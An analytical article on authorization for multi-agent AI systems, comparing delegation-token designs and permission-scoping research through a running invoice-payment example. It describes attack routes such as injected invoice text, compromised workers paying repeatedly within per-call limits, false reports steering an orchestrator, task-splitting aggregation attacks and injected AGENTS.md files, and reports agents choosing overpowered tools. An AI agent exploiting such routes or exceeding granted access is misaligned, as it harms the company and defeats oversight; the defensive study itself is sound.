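The chained format is a Biscuit token for delegation over several hops, and each delegation block must also include a written reason. When the work is finished, the last agent may add a completion block with a digest of the result and the cost. That agent reports on its own work, so its signature shows who made the claim but not whether it is true. Switching from the compact to the chained format requires a new token.

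The budget applies to each token, and the verifier doesn't keep a running total of what the worker has spent. Prakash leaves that tracking to the system that runs the agents.

Prakash wrote one implementation in Rust and one in Python and tested both on an Apple M3 Max computer. Over 1,000 runs, verifying a compact token of 356 bytes took an average of 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. For chained tokens, each figure comes from 100 runs:

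| Delegations | Size in Python (bytes) | Size in Rust (bytes) | Verification in Python (ms) | Verification in Rust (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 | 520 | 0.110 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 832 | 940 | 0.178 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 1,512 | 1,696 | 0.315 | 0.516 |
| 5 | 2,196 | 2,448 | 0.447 | 0.745 |

Both size and time grow by a roughly constant amount with each delegation. Prakash reports 340 to 380 bytes per delegation, which is correct from the second delegation onwards, but the first adds 388 bytes in Python and 420 in Rust. Rust was faster than Python for compact tokens but slower for chained ones. Prakash attributes this to the Rust library evaluating the Datalog rules more thoroughly, but reports no test of that explanation.

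AAT tokens are larger. Niyikiza estimates 1 to 4 KB for each, so even a chain of two will often exceed the 4 to 8 KB that many web servers accept in a request header. He therefore recommends sending the chain in the request body. AAT and AIP token sizes aren't directly comparable, since AIP's standard rules restrict which tool an agent can call but not the tool's individual arguments.

Prakash also measured tool calls over HTTP between programs on the same computer. A call without authentication took 0.301 milliseconds on average. The compact format added 0.222 milliseconds, and the chained format added 0.180.

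In the last performance test, an orchestrator delegated a task to a specialist agent, and both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Over ten runs, creating, delegating and verifying the tokens took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of a total of 2,749, or 0.086 percent. Verification alone took 1.455 milliseconds, at least five times as long as in the earlier test with one delegation, and Prakash doesn't explain the difference. Ten runs on one machine are not much evidence, but even if the token operations had taken ten times as long, they would still have made up less than one percent of the total.

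In Prakash's worked example, the verifier first fetches the root's public key from a website. Over a real network, this could take much longer than the signature checks unless the verifier has stored the key from an earlier request. A verifier under the AAT draft doesn't need to fetch anything, because its configuration already contains the trust anchor.

### The 600 attack attempts

Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each against AIP, against a system that used plain signed JWTs, and against one without signatures. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, and the unsigned system rejected none.

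| Attack | Rejected by AIP | Rejected by plain JWTs |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool outside the permission | 100 | 100 |
| Delegate beyond the maximum depth | 100 | 0 |
| Use a token that expired 60 seconds ago | 100 | 100 |
| Use a token signed with an unrelated key | 100 | 100 |
| Delegate without giving a reason | 100 | 0 |
| Change a character in the token | 100 | 100 |

The 600 attempts are weaker evidence than they seem, because they mainly confirm that the software enforces six of its own rules. Prakash designed the protocol, chose the attacks and ran the tests. Each attack targets a rule that AIP was built to enforce, and repeating it 100 times adds little, since the same check on the same kind of token should give the same answer every time.

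Plain JWTs failed to stop two attacks because they have no rules about delegation depth or reasons for delegating. AIP requires a reason but accepts any text that is not empty, so a compromised agent could write "routine task" and pass.

The comparison leaves out the systems that AIP would compete with, including macaroons, plain Biscuit tokens, and OAuth 2.1. Prakash names OAuth 2.1 as a baseline for future work. Testing against Biscuit would be particularly informative because AIP's chained format takes its signatures and rule evaluation from Biscuit, so the results would show how much security AIP adds.

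None of the six attacks uses a copied token that is still valid. Prakash acknowledges that the token alone doesn't stop someone from replaying it before it expires, and relies on encrypted connections and nonces to prevent this. An AIP identity can be a public key, so a delegation block can name the key of the agent that receives it. But the paper doesn't describe a step where that agent signs a request to prove it holds the key.

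As described, AIP's chained tokens are therefore bearer tokens, despite the name "Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens". Anyone who copied one could use it until it expired. A copied AAT chain, by contrast, would fail verification at step 10.

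## What is the most that a compromised worker can do?

A compromised worker can make only the calls that its own unexpired delegation tokens permit. Niyikiza lists this limit among the AAT draft's protections but gives no argument for it. The limit follows from the verifier's checks if the rest of the system meets certain assumptions, and the result also covers an attacker who controls several workers. But the limit applies to each call separately, so a worker can do far more damage with many permitted calls than with one.

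### The claim and its assumptions

Suppose an attacker controls some of the workers and can sign with their private keys. Call a token a grant if an honest party signed it and it names one of these workers' keys. If G₁ to Gₘ are the grants that haven't expired, every call that the verifier accepts from the attacker is in this set:

`C(G₁) ∪ C(G₂) ∪ ... ∪ C(Gₘ)`

A call counts as the attacker's if one of the attacker's keys signed its proof of possession. The symbol ∪ means set union, so at least one grant must permit the whole call. The attacker can't combine the supplier from one grant with the amount from another.

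The claim depends on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody can sign without the private key | A weak random number generator makes the orchestrator's key easy to guess |
| The root issuer is honest | It signs a root token for the attacker |
| The orchestrator is honest | It signs a token that lets the worker pay supplier C |
| Honest parties put the right public keys in tokens | The attacker swaps the worker's public key before it reaches the orchestrator |
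| The verifier does every check correctly | It skips the subsumption check |
| Every call reaches the tool through the verifier | The worker also has a password for the company's bank account |
| The tool interprets arguments as the token's issuer meant them | The issuer means 240 dollars and the tool pays 240 pounds |

The last assumption is easy to overlook. The verifier checks that the supplier is "B", but the payment tool looks up B's bank account. If someone has changed the account number in the company's supplier list, the verifier still permits the payment and the money goes to the wrong account. Niyikiza makes the tool responsible for finding the correct resource.

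### Why the limit holds

Suppose the verifier accepts a call from the attacker. The attacker presented a chain of tokens and a proof of possession signed with one of the attacker's keys.

1. The trust anchor verified the root token. Only the root issuer has the matching private key, so an honest party signed at least one token in the chain.
2. Let T be the last token in the chain that an honest party signed.
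3. T names one of the attacker's keys. If T is the leaf, it names the key that signed the proof of possession. If another token follows T, the key in T verified that token. This can't be an honest party's key, because then an honest party would have signed the next token and T would not be the last.
4. T is therefore a grant. It hasn't expired, because the verifier checks the expiry of every token.
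5. From T onwards, C(child) ⊆ C(parent) holds at every link, so C(leaf) ⊆ C(T). The verifier found the requested call in C(leaf), so the call is also in C(T).

In the example, the root issuer signed the root token and the orchestrator signed the worker's token. Suppose the orchestrator had allowed further delegation, and the compromised worker added three tokens below its own. The worker's token would still be the last one signed by an honest party. Whatever the three new tokens contained, the verifier would accept only payments of up to 240 to supplier B.

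The argument still holds if the orchestrator is compromised. The orchestrator then counts as another of the attacker's agents and the root token as a grant, so the limit rises to 5,000 per payment, and payments can go to any of the three suppliers.

The argument doesn't use the parent hash, which protects the record of who authorized a payment but not the limit on its amount.

### When one key signs both tokens and proofs

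The orchestrator can call tools itself, and it signs the proofs of possession for those calls with the same key it uses to sign its workers' tokens. This could undermine the argument, because an attacker who got the verifier to read one of these proofs as a delegation token would have a grant that the orchestrator signed without meaning to.

A common defence is a label in the signed header that identifies the object's type. DPoP, for example, requires the label `dpop+jwt` in every proof. The AAT draft defines no such label, so delegation tokens and proofs differ only in their claims. A delegation token must contain, among other claims, `cnf`, `par_hash`, `del_depth` and `authorization_details`. A proof has none of these four, so the verifier won't accept it as a token. A token can't pass as a proof because it has no `aat_id`, `aat_tool` or `hta`.

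An attacker who can influence the orchestrator's tool calls might try to add the missing claims through the arguments, for instance by getting the orchestrator to call a tool with an argument named `cnf`. This fails because the proof keeps all arguments inside `hta`, while the verifier reads a token's claims from the top level.

The separation still depends on what the orchestrator's software signs. An AAT verifier ignores top-level claims it doesn't recognize, so a single signed object with both sets of claims could pass as either kind. The orchestrator's software must therefore never let another program add top-level claims to a proof. As an extra precaution, the orchestrator can derive a token for a second key of its own and use that key only for tool calls.

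### The three kinds of compromise

An attacker who has only copied a token controls no keys, so the union of grants is empty and the verifier accepts no new calls from the attacker. The attacker could still resend a request that the worker had already signed, so the verifier needs its record of used proofs.

If an attacker steals the worker's private key, every unexpired token that names the key counts as a grant to the attacker. This includes tokens that the orchestrator signs after the theft, so a worker that keeps one key for months exposes more than a worker that uses a new key for each task. In the example, the thief can read invoice 102 and pay supplier B up to 240 per call until 12:10. The worker's token permits no further delegation, but this depth limit only controls which keys can appear in a chain. The thief can still give the stolen key to someone else or sign requests for them.

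A steered worker has the same limit, because the argument does not depend on why the worker signed a request. Within that limit, the small print on invoice 102 could still get the worker to pay supplier B too much, too little or more than once. An overpayment is useful to an attacker who works for supplier B, but much less useful to anyone else.

### Machine-checked models

The last step of the argument relies on the subsumption rules being sound, which is fairly easy to see for the AAT draft's nine core constraint types. Most of the rules compare two lists or two ranges directly. With `all`, a value that satisfies the child satisfies every child clause. Each parent clause has an equal or tighter clause in the child, so the value also satisfies every parent clause. With `any`, the value satisfies at least one child clause, and that clause is at least as tight as some parent clause, so the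 value satisfies that parent clause too. For nested clauses, the same reasoning applies from the innermost outwards.

This reasoning is about the written rules, which a program can still implement incorrectly. For example, a verifier might treat the number 240 and the text "240" as equal when it compares tokens, but as different when it checks calls. A child token could then replace its parent's ban on the number with a ban on the text, and so permit the number that its parent forbids.

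Nine constraint types give 81 possible pairs of parent and child types. Under the draft's rules, 19 of these pairs can be valid, and the verifier must reject the other 62. Niyikiza requires implementers to test every pair. His own verification is unfinished and combines three methods. Alloy, which searches small cases for counterexamples, covers the rules about sets. Z3, a solver for logical formulas, covers the numeric and nested rules, and automatically generated tests cover the software. All three concern subsumption and do not amount to a machine-checked proof of the whole containment claim.

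Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, reports a finished check, but of a different design. A central service signs every delegation token, and agents can't create tokens themselves. The design has seven properties:

| Property | What it requires | In the machine-checked model? |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A child's permissions are within its parent's | Yes |
| P2 | The delegated task fits the user's original intent | No |
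| P3 | Every policy rule from the start of the chain still applies | Yes |
| P4 | An auditor can reconstruct the chain behind any action | Yes |
| P5 | The service limits unauthorized actions after it detects a violation | Yes |
| P6 | An agent uses only permitted operations | Yes |
| P7 | An agent's output has only permitted types | Yes |

Patil described the system in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system can move from one state to another. A program called TLC then explored every reachable state in two versions of the model. The larger version had 2,744,789 states, and TLC found no violation of the six properties. Patil did not include intent because the service judges it with a language model, which can be wrong.

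The check is good evidence that the rules of the modelled design are consistent with each other. It doesn't verify the service's code, and Patil acknowledges that the properties hold only if the service implements them correctly. The check is also little evidence about AAT chains. In SentinelAgent, P1 compares sets of permitted actions and has no equivalent of the AAT draft's limits on individual arguments. The trusted service also does this comparison itself, before it signs.

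Patil also tested the system on DelegationBench v4, a set of 516 scenarios he designed. The system blocked all 150 attacks and none of the 366 legitimate requests. As with Prakash's 600 attack attempts, these attacks mostly target rules the system was built to enforce. P6 and P7 together blocked all 150, so the intent check did not improve the combined score.

The results table lists an 88.3 percent detection rate for the intent check alone on the 150 attacks. This can't be a direct count, since detecting 132 attacks would be 88.0 percent and detecting 133 would be 88.7. Patil may have carried the figure over from a separate test on 190 training examples, which had the same rate. When attackers carefully reworded their requests, the intent check caught only 3 of 23.

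AITH, a delegation protocol by Chen, has a third kind of machine-checked proof. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reports that the Tamarin prover verified all five of AITH's security theorems under the Dolev-Yao model, in which the attacker controls the network and can read, block, alter and invent messages but can't break the cryptography. Tamarin can prove properties for any number of runs of a protocol, whereas TLC checks only the finite model it is given.

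Tallam's summary gives the number of theorems but not their statements, so it is unclear whether they include a containment result. Proofs of this type are about messages and keys, so they can show, for example, that an attacker never obtains a valid permission for 5,000, but not that a worker with a permission for 240 uses it sensibly.

### 72,000 in five minutes

Under the containment claim, a token limits what each call can do, but Niyikiza states that it doesn't restrict which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order, or how many times. The worker could pay invoice 102 before reading it, and could pay it repeatedly.

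The worker's token is valid from 12:05 to 12:10. By making one payment of 240 every second for those 300 seconds, a compromised worker could pay supplier B 72,000 for an invoice of 240. The verifier's record of used proofs wouldn't stop this, because the worker signs a new proof for each payment. At ten payments a second the total would be 720,000, so the maximum loss depends on how fast the payment tool works and how much money is in the account.

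The same calculation for the orchestrator shows that a limit per call can do little to limit the total. Its token permits payments of up to 5,000 each for an hour, so at one payment a second, a compromised orchestrator could pay out 18 million.

A shorter lifetime reduces the total in proportion. Niyikiza recommends that a leaf token last only as long as one tool call should take. If the worker's token lasted 10 seconds, the worker could pay 2,400 at one payment a second. But the worker also has to read the invoice and decide what to do in that time, and a slow model response could use up the 10 seconds.

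Tallam describes Parakhin's work on limiting permissions by number of operations instead of by time. If an agent makes v calls per second and its permission lasts for t seconds after it should have ended, the number of unauthorized calls can grow in proportion to v × t. A limit of n operations caps that number at n, however fast the agent works. The worker in the example needs two calls, one to read the invoice and one to pay it. A limit of two calls would cap the loss at 480, because a compromised worker could skip reading the invoice and pay twice. A separate limit of one call for each tool would cap the loss at 240.

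The verifier could also keep a running total of the money paid. It would have to add each payment to the total for every token in the chain, not just the leaf. Otherwise, a worker that could delegate might create ten child tokens and spend the full limit under each. All verifiers that accept the chain would also have to share the totals, just as they share the record of used proofs.

The AAT draft cannot express either kind of limit, because each of its constraints tests one argument of one call without considering earlier calls. Niyikiza suggests rate limits, audit logs and monitoring as additional controls. For invoices, the payment tool is probably the best place to enforce a total, since it can look up how much the company still owes. If each payment had to name its invoice and the tool rejected any payment above the outstanding amount, the worker could pay 240 for invoice 102 and nothing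 more. The root token would have to include the invoice as an argument of `pay_supplier`.

### Permissions that are harmless separately

An attacker who controls ten workers can make any call that at least one of them could make. The verifier checks each call separately, so it doesn't detect when several permitted calls together do something the company would have refused.

Many companies forbid one employee from both adding a supplier and paying it. Suppose one worker may update supplier details and another may pay suppliers. Neither worker can both create a false supplier and pay it, but an attacker who controls both workers can. The containment claim still holds, because each call is within a grant. To preserve the company's rule, the root issuer would have to avoid granting both permissions for the same task, or the verifier would have to keep a record of who made earlier changes.

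Information combines in a similar way. Tallam uses the term "aggregation inference" for when an agent draws a conclusion from several sources it is allowed to read, but the person asking has no right to that conclusion. For example, if one worker reads staff schedules and another reads anonymous complaints, the records together could show who made each complaint. Tokens don't restrict what workers tell each other, so the two can combine their results without making a call that the verifier would see.

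Tallam cites two studies that suggest this is a practical problem. In the first, the attack split a legitimate request into subtasks that were each harmless but together broke security policy, and it succeeded in 71 percent of cases across 14 business scenarios. In the second, Li showed that agents with web search could connect anonymous interviews to named people through steps that each seemed harmless. Both attacks get past systems that check one step at a time, as an AAT verifier does.

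Patil's paper appears to give a more reassuring answer. Under one of its theorems, two delegation chains are safe together if they share no data or only read the same data. If they also write to shared data, the central service has to check them again after a change. In a test of 50 pairs of chains, 45 were safe without this check and all 50 were safe with it.

But "safe" here means that each chain still has the seven properties. None of these covers what someone could learn from both chains together, so the two workers that read schedules and complaints would count as safe. In their review of agent authorization, Surapani and colleagues name enforcement while agents are running and limits on combined access as the two main unresolved gaps.

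### A false report to the orchestrator

A worker has to report what it found or did to the orchestrator, and a compromised worker can send a false report. Suppose it reports that invoice 102 is really for 5,000 and that the money should go to supplier C. The orchestrator has not been compromised, but it accepts the report because it has no other information about the invoice.

The orchestrator might make the payment itself. The containment claim doesn't cover this call, because the orchestrator's key signed the proof. Or the orchestrator might give the worker a new token that allows a payment of 5,000 to supplier C. An honest party would have granted this token, so the worker's limit would rise. Either way, the attacker could cause the payment, and the verifier would correctly accept it.

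The worker's token therefore limits the calls the worker can make, but not the effects of its reports. If other agents act on those reports, the attacker may be able to use any authority those agents have. The orchestrator then becomes the confused deputy, and the worker's report has the same role as the small print on the invoice.

Surapani and colleagues describe this situation with two graphs. The delegation graph shows who gave authority to whom, and in a well-designed system authority only narrows along it. The information graph shows where content came from and where it can go. A worker's report travels up to the orchestrator, where it can influence decisions made with more authority than the worker has. They propose that a system check both graphs before each tool call, to establish whether the permission exists and whether the content behind the request should be able to trigger its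 use. An AAT chain contains only the delegation information.

SentinelAgent's check on outputs helps only a little. It would stop a worker from returning a type of output that the service had not permitted, such as a demographic profile in place of a summary. Patil notes that the check can't detect false content within a permitted type. It would therefore miss a report that gives 5,000 in place of 240.

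The company can reduce this risk by having the orchestrator take important values from a source that the worker can't change. For example, if the orchestrator gets the supplier and the amount owed from the company's own purchase records, it doesn't need to trust the worker about either. This works less well for tasks meant to discover something new, such as finding the cheapest supplier.

### Signed task histories

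*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) measures how much harm false reports can do and tests whether signed records help find the agent responsible. It studies hop-by-hop systems, which have no orchestrator. Each agent does part of the task, adds its result, and sends the remaining work to another agent of its choice.

The experiment used HiddenBench, a set of problems in which each agent has only some of the necessary facts. Four agents, one of them malicious, attempted each of 20 problems five times. The experiment was run separately with two language models, gpt-6.1-sol and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Without an attacker, the agents answered 91 percent of the problems correctly with gpt-6.1-sol and 38 percent with Qwen3.8-27B.

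In one attack, the malicious agent passed a false intermediate result to the next agent. This made the final answer wrong in 46 percent of runs with gpt-6.1-sol, a strong model, and 86 percent with Qwen, counting only runs in which the malicious agent took part and the system would otherwise have been right. The rate may be lower for an orchestrator with its own records, because agents in HiddenBench must rely on facts they can't check.

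In other attacks, some agents sent work back and forth or added useless text, which raised token use to as much as 7.7 times the normal level (tokens here are the pieces of text that the model processes). Some asked other agents about their past tasks, which revealed up to 94 percent of the relevant stored text with gpt-6.1-sol. These attacks used ordinary messages between agents, which a verifier in front of a payment tool would not check.

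As a defence, Laws and colleagues had every agent sign each message it sent. If H is a hash function, message number i looks like this:

```
mᵢ = (task ID, time, i, deadline, sender, receiver, result,
      remaining work, allowed agents, H(mᵢ₋₁))
σᵢ = Sign(sender's private key, H(mᵢ))
```

The hash of the previous message links the messages in order, much as the parent hash links delegation tokens. This creates a signed history of the work, whereas an AAT chain is one of permissions. An attacker can't alter an honest agent's message, or replace the message before it, without forging a signature or finding two messages with the same hash. If an agent signs two different messages for the same step, the signatures together are evidence of misconduct.

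Even so, signatures don't always identify one culprit. If an agent rejects a message and claims its signature is invalid, either the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is making a false accusation. An outsider can't tell which, so the system blames both.

Four of the 13 attacks altered the user's task or the record of completed work. Agents that checked the full history detected all four during the run, but could not tell which of two agents was responsible. The other nine followed the protocol. A malicious agent could sign a false result in the correct format, and it would pass every cryptographic check. The history proved which agent had sent the result, but not whether it was true.

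For these nine attacks, a language model audited the history. Across all 13 attacks, the system blamed the malicious agent 98 percent of the time. Its precision, which falls when it blames more than one agent, was 83 percent. False intermediate results were the hardest to trace, and the auditor named the right agent in 83 percent of those cases.

These figures don't show how well the auditor would detect an attack that nobody suspected. It was told that exactly one agent was malicious and to choose one even if none seemed obviously guilty, so it would accuse an honest agent whenever no attack had taken place. Laws and colleagues intended the auditor for cases where a user already suspects a problem, but the user might not notice a false result that looks plausible.

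In the payment example, a signed history would show that the worker's key signed the false report and that the orchestrator then authorized 5,000 for supplier C. This would help the company find the compromised worker, but only after the payment. The researchers also assumed that malicious agents don't work together, so their results don't cover two workers that confirm each other's false reports.

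## How closely can permissions be fitted to a task?

A worker's token limits the damage only if the orchestrator chose the token's permissions well, and cryptography plays no part in that choice. A verifier enforces a permission to pay any of three suppliers up to 5,000 just as exactly as a permission to pay supplier B up to 240, and it can't check which of the two the task needed.

### Choosing before the lookup

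So far, the orchestrator has known the invoice number (102), supplier (B) and amount (240) that the worker needed. But if the clerk writes only "settle the outstanding invoice", the orchestrator can guess the tools, `read_invoice` and `pay_supplier`, but doesn't know the invoice number, supplier or amount until someone looks them up. A token signed at this point has to allow a wide range of values for those arguments.

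The orchestrator could split the work, with one token for reading the invoices and a later one for the payment. The payment token can then be narrow, but its limits depend on what the lookup returned. If the supplier and amount come from the text of invoice 102, the person who wrote its small print has helped set the limits meant to restrict them.

Many existing permission systems can't express such a narrow choice. An OAuth permission is a named scope, which a service defines in advance for a type of action, such as starting a transfer. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that a scope covers the action but not the values in the user's request. For example, an agent with a $500 limit could pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

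A task may also have no single smallest permission. Suppose a second tool, `schedule_transfer`, could also pay invoice 102. A token for either tool would be enough, but each permits something the other doesn't. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem in published lists of scopes. It notes that ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of whether agents choose needlessly powerful tools, discards scenarios in which the difference in privilege is ambiguous. The benchmark's scores therefore describe only the clear cases.

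### Fixed permissions for each role

The simplest method is to give every payment worker the same permissions. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) recommends this role-based approach. An administrator chooses the permissions before any invoice arrives, so injected text can't influence the choice. But the administrator may misjudge what the role needs. The permissions also have to cover every task the role might involve, which for a payment worker could mean every supplier and the largest invoice the company ever receives. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes using the role only as an upper limit, with a classifier that selects permissions for each task.

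*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measured excess permissions in connectors, which link ChatGPT or Claude to services such as Gmail and request a fixed set of scopes when the user first connects them. For each one, the paper compared the operations those scopes allowed with the smallest set that would support the connector's listed actions.

Six of the nine connectors requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and its Google Calendar connector had access to 12 when it needed 5. The extra permissions included changing and deleting emails and events, although the interface advertised only read access. These figures are from late 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

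Role permissions may also specify only the names of tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent can use but by default don't authorize each call. In such a framework, a role that includes `pay_supplier` doesn't limit which supplier the agent pays or how much.

### A policy written by a person

Rules can cover a tool's arguments as well as the tool itself. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which an agent requests permission before each tool call and states its purpose. A policy engine checks the request against written rules. If the request passes, the engine signs a short-lived token, which a gateway checks before the tool runs. In the sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and permits one call.

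The model supplies the stated purpose, so injected text can lead it to give a false one. AgentCap therefore also checks where important arguments came from. Whoever writes the policy marks the user's request and certain data fields as trusted, and free text as untrusted. AgentCap rejects a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted content.

The clerk's request doesn't name a supplier, so the company would have to mark its purchase records as trusted before the worker could pay anyone. A payment to supplier C would then fail if C appeared only in the small print. But if the worker had also read the purchase records for all three invoices, C would appear in trusted data too. The check, as Suresh and Gao describe it, would accept C, because it tests only whether a trusted source contains the name, not whether C is owed money for invoice 102.

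With this method, the person who can be misled is the policy's writer, who might, for example, trust the wrong source. Suresh and Gao acknowledge that AgentCap can't correct such a mistake. Rules can also conflict. An analysis program found that two rules in their customer-service policy together made it impossible to delete a customer.

Writing rules for each tool takes work, and Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns one-page written policies into rules for tool calls, but some of the compiled rules were broader than the policy clauses or differed from them in other ways.

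Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt injection attacks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 with attacks, covering banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases with attacks, and they added 51 without. They wrote the policies by hand and froze them before the runs.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
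|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | Down 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | Down 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | Down 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | Down 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o were aimed only at producing a text reply, which a check on tool calls can't stop. The others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or values from fields that it left unlabelled. AgentCap issued valid tokens for those calls because the policy allowed them.

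Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance. The people who wrote the policies had also read the benchmark's user task descriptions. A company that writes a policy before it knows the tasks would probably block more legitimate work.

### A permission proposed by a model

A language model can write a new permission for each task, so nobody has to anticipate every request. The model may misinterpret the request, but if the request is its only input, the author of an invoice can't influence the permission. If the model also reads the invoice, injected text can lead it to propose a broader permission.

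Models can also grant too much permission without any attack. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to help write roughly 2,600 test requests for ten real applications, such as Gmail and Slack. They gave each tested model a list of planned calls and the scopes that allowed each call, and asked it for the smallest sufficient permission. They compared its answer with an optimization program's.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the optimal answer in 70 to 83 percent of cases, and two smaller open models found it in 20 to 34 percent. For requests that involved several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many operations as the program's on average, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 2.19 times as many. Errors were more common where scopes overlapped, as in Google Calendar, where the scopes offer more than one way to authorize 24 of the 37 operations.

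Newer models may do better, but the test was easier than the clerk's request because the models didn't have to determine which calls the task needed.

MiniScope itself uses the optimization program instead of a model. But the program takes the agent's plan as given, so if injected text adds "delete this email" to the plan, the program finds the smallest permission that includes deletion. MiniScope relies on the user to refuse that permission.

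Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, tested choosing permissions before the agents read any untrusted content. In their system, CapScope, a model proposes a permission ceiling for the whole task based only on a developer's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code freezes that ceiling before any agent opens a file. An orchestrator then requests part of it for each worker. One worker runs the tests, another edits the source code, and a third runs the tests again.

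The experiment used five small Python repair tasks. The researchers put injected text in five places and ran each combination three times with the model qwen3.5-flash, or 75 runs for each kind of permission.

| Permissions | Runs with a successful attack | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
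| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The shared policy had to let every agent edit source code because one of them needed to. An agent that read injected text in the test results could therefore make the edit the attacker wanted. Under CapScope, the worker that ran the tests had no permission to edit. The injections still led the model to attempt the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs.

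The company could divide its work in the same way. One worker would read the invoice without permission to pay, and another would pay from the purchase records without seeing the small print.

All three successful attacks on CapScope used `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that the orchestrator usually reads. Freezing the ceiling limits what the orchestrator can grant, but injected text can still influence which worker gets which part. Bouras and colleagues warn that their tasks were small and they tested only one model. The attack rates may be quite different on larger tasks or with other models.

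### A narrow start with further requests

A worker could instead start with permission to read invoice 102 and ask for more after reading it. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with few permissions and requesting others when needed. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends using temporary credentials and granting extra permissions only at the time of use.

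This approach helps when the task itself is in untrusted content. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Nobody knows which tools the agent needs until it reads that email. Another email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The legitimate tasks and the attack both require more tools, and both reach the system through email.

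In Progent, a model writes the first policy from the user's request and can propose changes after each tool call. The Z3 solver compares the calls allowed before and after each proposed change, much as a subsumption check compares a parent token with its child. A change that only narrows the policy takes effect automatically, and any other change needs approval. Injected text can mislead the model into proposing an expansion, but it can't make the solver treat that expansion as a narrowing, so the approver has to recognize the attack.

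Shi and colleagues tried several ways of approving changes on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy kept unchanged | 2.5% |
| Every proposed change approved | 1.0% |
| A person reviewed the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Approving every change worked better than keeping the first policy, probably because most changes narrowed it. For example, once the agent knows the user's Slack name, the policy can limit messages to that name. Only 6 percent of the changes expanded the policy. This figure doesn't show how often a user would be interrupted, because it is a share of policy changes, not tasks. Shi and colleagues also allowed harmless read-only tools from the start, which probably avoided many requests.

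Zhu and colleagues estimated the burden on users by simulating three months of Gmail requests. MiniScope asked for confirmation in 18 to 60 percent of cases, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Real users may tire of these questions and approve requests without reading them, an effect the simulation could not measure.

*MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for systems with several agents, uses a model to compare each call with the authorized scope. The system denies the call if there is a clear mismatch, and requests confirmation if the result is uncertain or the model fails to return one.

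Permissions can also outlast the need for them. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from maintaining least privilege for as long as a grant exists. MiniScope's "Always allow" button, for example, keeps a permission for all future sessions. Delegation tokens reduce this problem if they expire soon after the task.

In the payment example, the orchestrator can sign an extra token for anything within its own permissions, but it needs the root issuer to authorize a payment above 5,000. A compromised worker may give a false reason for requesting the extra token.

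### Signed tokens and ordinary policy checks

AgentCap was the only system in these experiments that put permissions in signed tokens. MiniScope, Progent and CapScope rely on a trusted program that stores the permissions and checks each call.

AgentCap's results don't show how much the signatures contributed. On the benchmarks, Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with an unprotected agent and with Progent, but not with the same rules enforced without signatures. The attacks were attempts to redirect the agent, not to forge or steal tokens, so an ordinary check of the same rules should have blocked the same calls. Signatures become useful when a verifier can't rely on a shared record of permissions, for example because another company runs it.

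Suresh and Gao tested delegation separately, using scenarios they wrote themselves. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to increase delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. But a delegated AgentCap token keeps its parent's action and resource, and only its budget, lifetime and remaining delegation depth can be reduced. An orchestrator with access to all bank transfers therefore can't delegate access only to transfers for supplier B, although the AAT draft allows this.

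CapScope gave each worker narrower permissions, but without signatures. In a test with a coordinator and six workers under one shared policy, Progent blocked more than 95 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. None of these experiments measured what happens when an orchestrator signs a narrower token for each worker's task.

### Do tight permissions break open-ended work?

Developers often can't predict what an agent will need for research or debugging. If each missing permission stops the work, they may go back to granting everything. Zhu and colleagues note that people who build their own agents often grant too much access because permissions are complicated to configure. Agents then tend to use the access they have. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30 percent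 of 544 scenarios.

The experiments also show that restrictions can make tasks fail or take longer. In two CapScope runs, the repair failed because the ceiling left out permission to edit the source code. The mean time was more than twice as long as without restrictions, partly because agents kept repeating calls that CapScope had refused.

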